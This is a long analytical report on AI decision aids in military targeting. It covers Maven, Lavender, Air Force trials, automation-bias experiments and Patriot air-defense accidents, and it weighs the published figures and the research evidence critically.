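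The organizers saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant outputs from the AI. But the simulation couldn't fully include weather, so people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A plan valid in such a simulation could still fail in a real storm.

### Joining the tools together

The 2025 trials each tested one kind of decision. In May 2026 the Air Force combined three of these decisions in a trial called MASH. One tool identified objects, a second matched them with weapons or other capabilities, and a third produced courses of action. In each simulation, the three tools came from different companies, and Air Force software passed data between the tools.

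Captain Adam Sochia, one of the battle managers, said that one tasking used to take his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the software they could complete five or six in that time, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Colonel John Ohlund, who was in charge, said that early trends showed a significant gain in speed but that analysis was still under way. Sochia's account is good evidence that the tools saved his team time, but it doesn't show how many of the taskings were right.

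Accuracy matters more when one tool feeds another. If each of the three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the first tool misidentifies a fishing boat as a missile boat, the second can still choose a suitable weapon for a missile boat and the third a good route, so the plan will look sound to anyone who checks only the last step.

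### How Maven gets from a detection to a strike

The Maven Smart System does similar work in real wars. CSIS describes most of the sequence, and Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, adds the path to approval:

1. *Collecting.* Maven brings satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other data onto one map. The U.S. command for the Middle East was using 179 data sources in 2024.
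2. *Detecting.* Image-recognition software finds possible targets and draws a yellow box around each one.
3. *Reviewing.* An analyst confirms or rejects the software's label.
4. *Matching.* The user compares the ranked aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. *Approving.* The request goes through the chain of command on screen.
6. *Striking and assessing.* After the strike, users store the damage assessment in the same system.

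Much of the time saved comes from not having to move detections between systems by hand. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, now let users ask questions about the data in ordinary language. Bateman and Manson (2026) explain in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* that these models speed up the steps between finding a target and deciding what to do, but don't find the targets themselves.

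The published figures on Maven's speed don't show whether reviewing and approving, the steps that depend on a person's judgment, have become shorter too.

### What the target figures count

The best-known figure is a rise from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day, which comes from Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Maven. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), this is how many targets Maven could "process" before and after it gained language models. Processing a target is different from striking it, and the figure may include candidates that someone looked at and dismissed. CSIS notes that Manson's book makes a matching claim of a fivefold gain in speed, which it attributes to an unnamed official.

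The actual pace of strikes has been much lower than Maven's reported capacity. The United States went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Maven's reported capacity is at least ten times that later pace.

CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but Manson said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the total "doesn't have to be because of AI". Her caution seems right, because planners can prepare the targets for an opening day well in advance. That makes the first day's total a poor measure of how fast anyone found or checked them. A better measure would be the number of moving targets that staff found and struck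 on the same day, but no such count is public.

The running totals are also inconsistent. Manson gave the military's count as 7,800 targets in an interview published in late March and about 12,000 in one published on April 9, which works out at roughly 300 a day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 after one month, which is too high to fit those figures. O'Connor also reports that the U.S. commander told Washington in July that the target list was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former U.S. official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

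Another common figure comes from exercises. About 20 people in the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff, according to Probasco. The comparison measures output per person. An exercise has no real civilians to misidentify and no enemy trying to kill the staff or jam their satellites. The figure also leaves out the software companies, at least 21, that helped develop the system.

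Probasco reports that Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to attack one. If a cell of 20 people had to meet that goal, with one person making each decision, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

In 2022 the corps used Maven to send Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets, and Ukrainian forces then decided what to attack. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that the corps shared 70 locations on some days and 267 on its busiest. Unlike the earlier figures, these are counts of locations shared.

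### The dispute over Lavender

The time a person spends on each target is central to a dispute about Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972, an Israel-based magazine, that officers early in the war had approval to adopt Lavender's lists without checking the underlying intelligence. In the excerpt in Longreads (2024), one source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was male. UPI (2024) also quotes an officer who spent 20 seconds on each target and did dozens of them.

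The Israeli military (the IDF) rejects this description. In *IDF Response as Sent to the Guardian*, it says that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and someone to assess the expected civilian harm from each strike. UPI quotes a spokesman as saying that every intelligence target also needs approval from an intelligence officer and a field commander.

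These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the officers describe what they did, while the military describes what its rules require. An analyst could have spent 20 seconds on a name that other people then examined for much longer. The later checks may also have been just as quick, or people may have skipped them when there were too many names. The military's reply gives no review time. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, points out that the reply doesn't explicitly deny the 20 seconds, but that doesn't confirm the figure either.

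Elliott, a war crimes researcher, also tried to estimate the workload. Israel said it had struck 3,600 targets in about the first 100 hours of its air campaign, or 36 an hour. He guessed that about ten military lawyers were on duty at a time and found it implausible that so few could review targets diligently at that pace. But if the lawyers had shared the targets equally, each would have had almost 17 minutes per target. That may be too short for a difficult case, but it is 50 times as long as 20 seconds. The 3,600 targets also probably included sites the military had approved before the war, and they aren't the same as Lavender's list of people.

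Cox, a former U.S. military lawyer, replied to Elliott in the comments that a lawyer doesn't have to review every target and that such a review isn't always feasible in a large war. He also warned against relying on unnamed sources. Fortune (2024) noted that it couldn't verify the officers' accounts.

The similar accounts from several officers are substantial evidence that some reviews were very short, but they don't show how long the whole process took for a typical strike. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the military's use of AI seems to have been more about speed than accuracy, but that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without access to the military's systems. Records of when each reviewer opened a file, what they looked at and how many names they rejected would largely settle the matter.

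The difference is large when a list is long. Elliott cites four sources who said Lavender had marked 37,000 people. Reviewing that many names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and more than 12,000 hours at 20 minutes each.

### A queue of 5,000 candidates

The same arithmetic applies to any system that produces candidates for people to review. Suppose software produces 5,000 candidates a day, as Maven reportedly could, and 20 reviewers work ten hours each. That gives 200 hours of review time, or 144 seconds per candidate if one person reviews each and nobody takes a break.

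If 10% of the candidates are false and reviewers catch 80% of those, they catch 400 of the 500 false candidates and pass 100. If they have half as long and catch only 60%, they pass 200. The accuracy figures and the number of reviewers are assumptions for illustration.

Halving the review time would let reviewers either go through the same 5,000 candidates in five hours and do something else with the rest of the day, or go through 10,000 in the full day.

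| | 5,000 candidates in 10 hours | 5,000 candidates in 5 hours | 10,000 candidates in 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for each candidate | 144 seconds | 72 seconds | 72 seconds |
| False candidates (10%, assumed) | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Share that reviewers catch (assumed) | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| **False candidates that pass** | **100** | **200** | **400** |
| All candidates that pass, if reviewers reject no genuine ones | 4,600 | 4,700 | 9,400 |

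Doubling the number of candidates and halving the time raise the number of false candidates approved from 100 to 400. A commander who sees only percentages could miss this, because the share of approved candidates that are false rises only from about 2% in the first column to about 4% in the third.

Better software could make up for the shorter reviews by producing fewer false candidates. With 5,000 candidates and 72 seconds for each, the number of false ones that pass falls back to 100 if only 5% of the candidates are false before review. With 10,000 candidates, the software would have to reduce that share to 2.5%.

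The result also depends heavily on the assumed error rate of 10%. This matches the rate +972 reported for Lavender, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), but it can't be applied to another system. Kraus reports that Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time in its early use in Somalia. If half of the 5,000 candidates were false, reviewers who had 144 seconds for each and caught 80% of the false ones would still approve 500 of them. About one in six approved candidates would be false.

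Reviewers can spend less time on easy candidates and more on hard ones. If 4,000 are easy and take a minute each, the other 1,000 can have eight minutes each. This works only if someone can tell which ones are easy. If the software sorts them by confidence, a school that it confidently labels as a barracks will get only a minute of review. Reviewers should therefore also give the longer review to a random sample of the candidates marked easy.

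### More judgment or more targets

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, makes the best case that speed leaves more time for judgment. CSIS reports that he told an interviewer his staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analyzing it. On that rough estimate, an hour's work included less than two minutes of analysis. If software cut the gathering to 10 minutes, an analyst could spend 20 minutes on analysis and still finish in half the time.

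More thorough analysis could save lives. Kraus describes a 2021 U.S. drone strike in Kabul that did not involve Maven and killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team argued that the civilians would have lived if the military had started using AI to analyze its drone video sooner. Nobody can test that claim, but software that detects a child at the edge of a picture would give a crew a reason to stop. Elizabeth Frost, who leads the DASH trials for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said after another trial in July 2026 that well-designed software can free up an operator's mental resources, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*.

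But those who use or buy the software often describe its benefit as more output. Sochia's team used the time saved to complete more taskings, and the Army defines its goal in decisions per hour. Manson told GZERO Media that the pace was eroding people's ability to cross-check, and she described a targeter who kept clicking "accept". Kraus adds that when targeting becomes more efficient, leaders may choose to strike more often, including in places where civilians are at risk. Total harm to civilians could then rise even if each strike were more accurate.

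Larry Lewis, a former U.S. government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He said AI can speed up these errors if it only copies the existing process. A reviewer with faster software can still fail to ask whether a building's use has changed since the last photograph.

There is little evidence on which effect is larger in practice. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined the early use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. But the number of strikes that Maven's software assisted in its early years is still secret, so it is hard to separate the software's effect from changes in the war. The analysis also covers early versions of the software, and current versions may do better.

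A commander can decide how to use the saved time by setting the review time per candidate target before setting the number of targets. Suppose trials show that reviewers need five minutes to check a candidate properly. Twenty reviewers working ten hours can then check 2,400 a day. If the software produces 5,000 a day, the commander needs 42 reviewers or has to leave 2,600 candidates waiting. Leaving them waiting is safer than cutting each review to 144 seconds, but a person should choose which ones wait, because some matter more than others.

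The limit may be less restrictive than it seems. At 500 strikes a day, the upper end of the estimate for the Iran war, the same 20 reviewers could spend 24 minutes on each target the force attacks. They run short of time only if they also have to clear thousands of candidate targets that the force won't attack that day.

Some targets, such as a launcher about to fire, can't wait 24 minutes. The commander could keep four of the 20 reviewers free for those and assign the other 16 to the regular queue. Each of the 500 targets would still get about 19 minutes of review. The urgent group needs a strict rule for what counts as urgent, or staff will start sending it ordinary targets to avoid the wait.

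## What experiments show about trusting the machine

A reviewer who has 19 minutes to review a target may still approve it in ten seconds. Extra time prevents mistakes only if people use it to check the machine. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied when people do this. Most of their subjects were students, cadets, doctors or members of the public, so the experiments are better at showing what makes errors more likely than at predicting how often soldiers will make them.

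### Why people stop checking

Automation bias can grow out of a sensible habit of skipping checks that rarely find mistakes. If checking a recommendation takes a minute, a reviewer who checks everything finds a mistake about every 20 minutes when the software is wrong once in 20 times, but only about every 100 minutes when it is wrong once in 100. After an hour of checks that all confirm the software's answer, the next one feels like wasted effort. Skipping it usually does no harm, so nothing discourages the reviewer from skipping the one after that. A deadline adds to the pressure to skip checks, because each minute spent checking leaves less time for the next recommendation.

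*Black Box Warning*, a medical article, describes this as taking the path of least resistance. It quotes the psychologist Linda Skitka and her co-authors, who argued from aviation research that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they already have.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. When an aid sometimes fails, people remember to check it.

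A force may still be better off with the more accurate aid, even if its user catches a smaller share of the mistakes. Suppose a steady aid makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and its user catches two, while a variable aid makes 100 and its user catches 60. The first user misses 80% of the mistakes and the second misses 40%, but the first approves eight bad recommendations and the second approves 40. However, when conditions change and the steady aid starts making 100 mistakes too, its user may be unprepared.

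An experiment on radiologists shows how large the effect can be. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong, which shows that experience reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Because everyone saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the later errors.

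*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists the conditions in which people are least likely to catch an imperfect aid's errors: the aid has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once, and they are at the end of a shift. All three could easily apply to someone supervising six drones.

### Nine thousand people identify airplanes

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, on a simple military task. Each person had to decide whether an airplane was friendly or hostile from a few features, such as the shape of its wings and tail. Participants practiced on five pictures with no time limit and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

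Ten test rounds followed. People had 10 seconds to identify each airplane, or 7 in the harder rounds, which also hid more of its features. In most rounds, a "teammate" then gave its own identification, and the person could keep or change the first answer. The experimenters varied three things at random:

- *Source.* The teammate was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
- *Description.* It had either had "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.
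- *Accuracy.* Its advice was either right or wrong.

In about one round in nine, no advice came and the first answer stood.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Using a statistical model, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that with AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

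The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because changing an answer isn't always a mistake. About half the advice was right, so the 25% includes people who corrected an error by following the algorithm. There is also little data at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. A more informative result, in the paper's appendix, is that among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. Those who knew more about AI seem to have chosen better when to take its advice.

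People who got all five practice pictures wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. The average person got 2.65 right, barely better than guessing. Taking advice from a well-tested algorithm is reasonable for someone who can't tell the airplanes apart, so it is hard to say how much of the switching was excessive trust.

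### West Point cadets and matched civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and her co-authors gave the same test to cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point. They emailed 529 cadets in a required course, and 236 completed the test. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The researchers looked for errors only in the easier rounds, where people could see enough of the airplane to work out the right answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0%. By the paper's count, the two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians.

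Cadets also paid more attention than civilians to how well tested their adviser was. Across all the advice they received, cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the source was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. It made little difference to them whether the source was human or AI. Civilians responded almost equally to the two descriptions of testing. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust, and a sensible user would respond this way to an accurate label. But a false label would also mislead the cadets more than the civilians. The labels in this experiment did not indicate whether advice was likely to be right, because the experimenters chose right and wrong advice at random whatever the description.

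The paper suggests that military training and education about AI may explain the cadets' advantage. Cadets knew more about AI and were more skeptical that it is more accurate than people. But in the statistical model, a person's AI background didn't significantly predict errors.

Cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, and the civilians got 52%. Cadets still had a clear advantage in the model that adjusts for practice scores, but five pictures are a rough measure of skill. Some of the cadets' apparent resistance to bad advice may therefore come from being better at recognizing airplanes.

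### What the percentages count

The same paper gives raw error rates of 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for civilians, and model estimates of 8.3% and 18.2%. The two sets differ almost entirely because their percentages are calculated from different totals.

The text describes the raw rates as covering trials in which the AI contradicted the person, but the totals match all the easy trials with AI advice. Each person had five easy rounds and received AI advice in about four-ninths of them, or roughly 1,560 trials for 702 civilians and 524 for 236 cadets. The paper reports 1,592 and 516. The advice was right in about half of these trials, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in that half. The model uses only trials with wrong advice.

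| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of all these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| As a share of wrong-advice trials (assuming half) | 18% | 8% |
| Model's estimate | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 | 229 |
| As a share of all these trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| As a share of correct-advice trials (assuming half) | 90% | 89% |

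The statistical model's figures are the better guide to how often people follow the machine when it is wrong. Cadets did so about one time in 12 (margin of error 4.4% to 12.1%), and civilians almost one time in five (15.0% to 21.3%). These ranges are fairly wide, but they don't overlap.

The last row shows a problem with the figures for algorithm aversion. If people rejected correct advice 90% of the time, they were ignoring it almost completely. More likely, the paper counted everyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice, including people whose first answer already matched the AI's recommendation.

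A rough check supports this. If cadets were right in 77% of the easy rounds, as they were in practice, the AI would have agreed with them in about 200 of the 258 trials with correct advice. That leaves fewer than 60 trials in which they could have rejected a correction, but the paper counts 229.

So the 45% doesn't show that people turn down good advice nearly half the time, or that aversion is more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer. To measure aversion, researchers would have to count only cases where the person was wrong, the machine was right, and the person refused to change their answer.

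### How far the cadet result reaches

The cadets were about 22 on average and had not yet served as officers. They took a 12-minute survey and earned a tiny amount of course credit whether or not their answers were right. An officer who has used one system for a year has had much longer to form a habit of accepting its advice.

People may not check a machine's advice much more carefully when a mistake has real consequences. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people could decline to answer a question. They declined far less often when they had AI advice. Putting money at stake made them somewhat more willing to decline, but the advice still had nearly the same effect. In one of the experiments, the money did make answers more accurate when people had AI advice, so stakes may still help with some kinds of error.

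The stakes are higher in medicine. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

The civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because recognizing an airplane doesn't depend on knowing about technology. But deciding whether to believe an algorithm might, and many people who hadn't used AI tools in 2022 had done so by 2025. Civilians tested in 2025 might have trusted the algorithm more or less than the 2022 group did. The civilians also came from nine countries and the cadets from one academy, and the model doesn't adjust for nationality.

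The test also covered only errors of commission, because people could change an answer only after receiving advice. It can't show whether cadets would notice a missile launcher that the software had failed to mark.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested for errors of omission. Participants missed prescribing mistakes when the software gave no alert, and they also acted on alerts that were wrong. Interruptions and more complicated tasks did not affect either kind of error, though the researchers had expected them to. When the software correctly flagged a mistake, participants made far fewer prescribing errors. An aid can therefore be worth having even if it causes some errors.

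### A robot that gave random advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight gray images in succession, each for about two-thirds of a second. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants chose again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

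The robot said it could make mistakes, but participants didn't know its advice was random. It disagreed with them half the time, whether or not they were right.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online group's final answers were less accurate than a coin toss because most of their first answers were right and they changed most of them.

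These rates aren't directly comparable with the cadets'. Holbrook and colleagues counted only trials in which the robot disagreed with the participant, while the model of the cadets also includes wrong advice that matched a cadet's own wrong answer. Excluding those cases, on the same assumption about practice scores, would raise the cadets' rate only to about 10%. The difference in tasks probably explains much of the remaining gap. In the easy rounds, the cadets had seen everything they needed to identify the airplane, whereas the drone participants had only a fading memory of a symbol and no way to check it.

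In the laboratory, people who gave way to the robot had been less sure of their first answer, rating their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who held firm. Giving way didn't make the laboratory group any more confident. Their confidence rose by about 16 points when the robot agreed with them, even though its agreement gave them no information. A commander who asks operators how sure they are could therefore mistake confidence that came from the machine for the operators' independent judgment.

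Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and suggest that people might have worked out that the robot was faulty because it disagreed so often. But without learning the right answers, few people could tell a random robot from one that is right 90% of the time in only 12 trials. Someone who is right 72% of the time should expect to disagree with the 90% robot about four times in 12, and the random robot disagreed six times.

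The participants' main mistake was to assume that the robot was good at the task. The online group rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and people who thought it more intelligent deferred to it more often. The robot's appearance mattered less, so a military display doesn't need a face to be persuasive. In the laboratory, people responded the same way to a physical robot and a projected one. Online, when the robot disagreed with them, people changed 65% of their identifications if it was a plain machine that showed its advice in a text box, compared with 68% if it was a talking humanoid.

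The researchers say the task does not resemble real military procedures and wasn't particularly stressful. They recommend testing soldiers and police officers on realistic tasks.

Some of this deference isn't specific to machines. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 U.S. military cadets work for three months with either a robot adviser or a human one. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians. After advice to minimize total deaths, 49% of those with the robot changed their judgment, as did 48% of those with the human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of the 30 who had changed did so again. The study had no group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. The dilemma also had no right answer, so the study measures how much advice influenced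 the cadets, not whether it led them into error.

### Army aviators who said one thing and did another

How much people say they trust a system is a poor predictor of how they will use it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 U.S. Army aviators on a simulator. The aviators had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications at the same time. They could hand any of the four tasks to automation, either by turning it on themselves or by accepting a prompt that appeared when their performance slipped.

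Neither the aviators' general trust in technology nor their stated trust in this system predicted how much they used it. Their use depended more on the task, and they turned on the automation most often for tracking and managing resources, which need constant adjustment. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. Aviators who had turned on the automation themselves tended to leave it on longer.

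The aviators' task scores rose by about one point with each 10% increase in their use of the automation. The automation didn't make the work feel easier, perhaps because the aviators kept watching what it did.

The aviators used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. The 70% version makes three times as many mistakes, so the same level of use leaves them three times as many to catch. But each trial lasted only about five minutes, which may be too short for them to notice the difference. With 17 people, the study could also have missed a modest change in behavior.

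An earlier experiment from the same laboratory had a similar result. Wilson, Long and colleagues, in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, gave 22 drone operators a target finder that was either 90% or 70% accurate. The two groups didn't clearly differ in how much they trusted it. The most tired operators trusted the accurate version more, and the inaccurate one less, than their fresher colleagues did, which doesn't fit the idea that tired people accept everything. However, dividing 22 people by two levels of accuracy and three of fatigue leaves about four in each group, so this pattern could easily be chance.

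### When time runs short

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had people look for targets in a simulated drone mission with an automated aid. People under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't. Depending more on a machine brings a person's accuracy closer to the machine's, which helps only if the machine is more accurate than the person.

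Having plenty of time can cause the opposite error. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarizes earlier work by Rice and Keller in which unhurried operators tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Operators under time pressure tended to follow it and did at least as well as the aid. This is clearer evidence of algorithm aversion than the cadets' 45%, because it compares people's results with what the machine would have achieved alone. It also suggests that a longer review does not always produce a better decision.

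A study of doctors helps distinguish how much people rely on a machine from how often it misleads them. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI estimates. The experts had limited time for half of the images. The AI improved their results overall, but about 7% of the time, experts gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one after seeing the AI's.

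Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate because hurried experts gave the AI's number more weight. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. This finding applies better to quantities, such as the number of civilians likely to be in a building, than to friend-or-foe decisions, which are either right or wrong. An officer in a hurry might move further toward a bad estimate without accepting bad estimates more often.

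Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence is that time pressure makes people rely more on tools. *Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence "robust", but Rosbach and colleagues call the findings mixed, because some experiments have found less reliance on automation when time was short. Under a deadline, some people may go with their own first impression because reading the machine's advice also takes time.

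Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested people matching missiles to missions. Under time pressure, participants used the automation significantly more often, but how they solved the problem didn't clearly change.

The harder rounds of the airplane experiments combined a shorter time limit with hidden features, so the results can't show which of the two made people change their answers more often.

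### The targeter who clicked "accept"

The Army artillery targeter whom Katrina Manson described to GZERO Media seems to have gone through the process seen in these experiments. He was skeptical of the software at first, came around to it, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little indication of why the machine had flagged each target.

This is one person's experience, reported by a journalist, and the account doesn't include how many of the targets were wrong. If nearly all of them were right, he may have been relying on the software about as much as he should. He may also have been accepting candidates for someone else to examine. The account is still useful because his doubts faded with use, and checking was difficult because he couldn't see the machine's reasons. The laboratory studies identify both as conditions in which people miss errors.

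A user may also click "accept" because the organization expects it. Horowitz and Kahn point to two 2003 accidents involving Patriot air-defense missiles, in which three people died. The system's automated tracking and identification had failed, and established practice was to default to its automated settings. If a unit's rules favor the machine's answer, even a skeptical operator may approve a mistake. Experiments on individuals don't capture this pressure from the organization.

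Historical cases of algorithm aversion are just as hard to classify. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as an example, but the official inquiry found that the ship's system recorded the airliner's climb, not that it identified the aircraft as civilian.

### Which errors to expect

The same unit, and even the same person, can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. The table shows which is more likely under different conditions.

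| Condition | Likelier error | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The aid has been right for a long time | Approving one of its rare mistakes | Fairly strong, from a review of many experiments, though mostly outside the military |
| The user is unsure and has nothing to check against | Giving up a correct judgment | Strong in Holbrook and colleagues' two experiments, but untested on soldiers |
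| Time is short and the aid is unreliable | Following wrong advice | Moderate, because studies of time pressure disagree |
| Time is ample and the aid is very reliable | Rejecting correct advice | Moderate, from laboratory tasks |
| The user has many tasks at once | Accepting a prompt without judging it | Weak, because Ranes and colleagues measured acceptance in 17 aviators but not whether it was a mistake |
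| The software gives no alert | Missing what it failed to flag | Good in medicine, but the airplane and drone-strike experiments didn't test it |

An operator could pass through several of these conditions in one night. Early on, with one drone to watch and a new target finder, the operator might waste time second-guessing correct alerts. By 4 a.m., after hundreds of good alerts and with six drones in the air, the operator might accept a false one in seconds. If fog has also made the software less accurate, the operator will be checking alerts less carefully just when more of them are wrong.

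## Designing the step where a person approves

Long before an operator accepts a false alert at 4 a.m., the screen's designer has decided how much of the work the software will do, what will happen if the operator does nothing, and what the operator will see before clicking.

### Which work to automate

Human-factors researchers divide the work into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A drone system might follow a vehicle with its camera, label it a launcher, recommend the nearest attack drone and send that drone. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. One widely used scale has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the person. Approval screens fall in the middle of the scale. Depending on the level, the computer offers several options, suggests one, acts if the person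 approves, or acts unless the person vetoes the action in time.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments on these stages and levels. More automation generally helped people while it worked but left them worse off when it failed, especially once the software went from analyzing information to choosing actions. This is a reason to automate information gathering heavily and to be more careful about automating the choice of action.

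The evidence comes largely from simplified tasks, though. In a reply to a fellow researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Automated information gathering also leads to errors of omission, which no approval screen can catch.

### Waiting for consent or acting unless stopped

In semi-automatic mode, the U.S. Army's Patriot air-defense system fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley describes both modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017), which draws on his more than 35 years of studying the system as a psychologist.

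The modes differ most when the operator is confused, distracted or too slow. In semi-automatic mode the system then holds fire and may let a real missile through, while in automatic mode it fires and may kill a friendly pilot.

There is a good case for automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Slides from a course published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to seven minutes for two types of Iraqi missile, and the crew has only part of that time to act. In a mass attack, operators approving each shot could fall fatally behind. Hawley accepts that such attacks require a high level of automation.

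Patriot's designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but that changed after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent.

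### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even a very low rate of identification errors was likely to lead to a friendly aircraft being hit eventually.

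At 2:48 a.m. on March 23, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, got no reply, and fired.

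The British inquiry found that the missing reply was weaker evidence of a threat than it seemed. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't show. The battery also hadn't loaded the codes for a second, simpler query that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no wide picture of the air traffic around them. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered so many types from around the world that it also fit a Tornado coming in to land.

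The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

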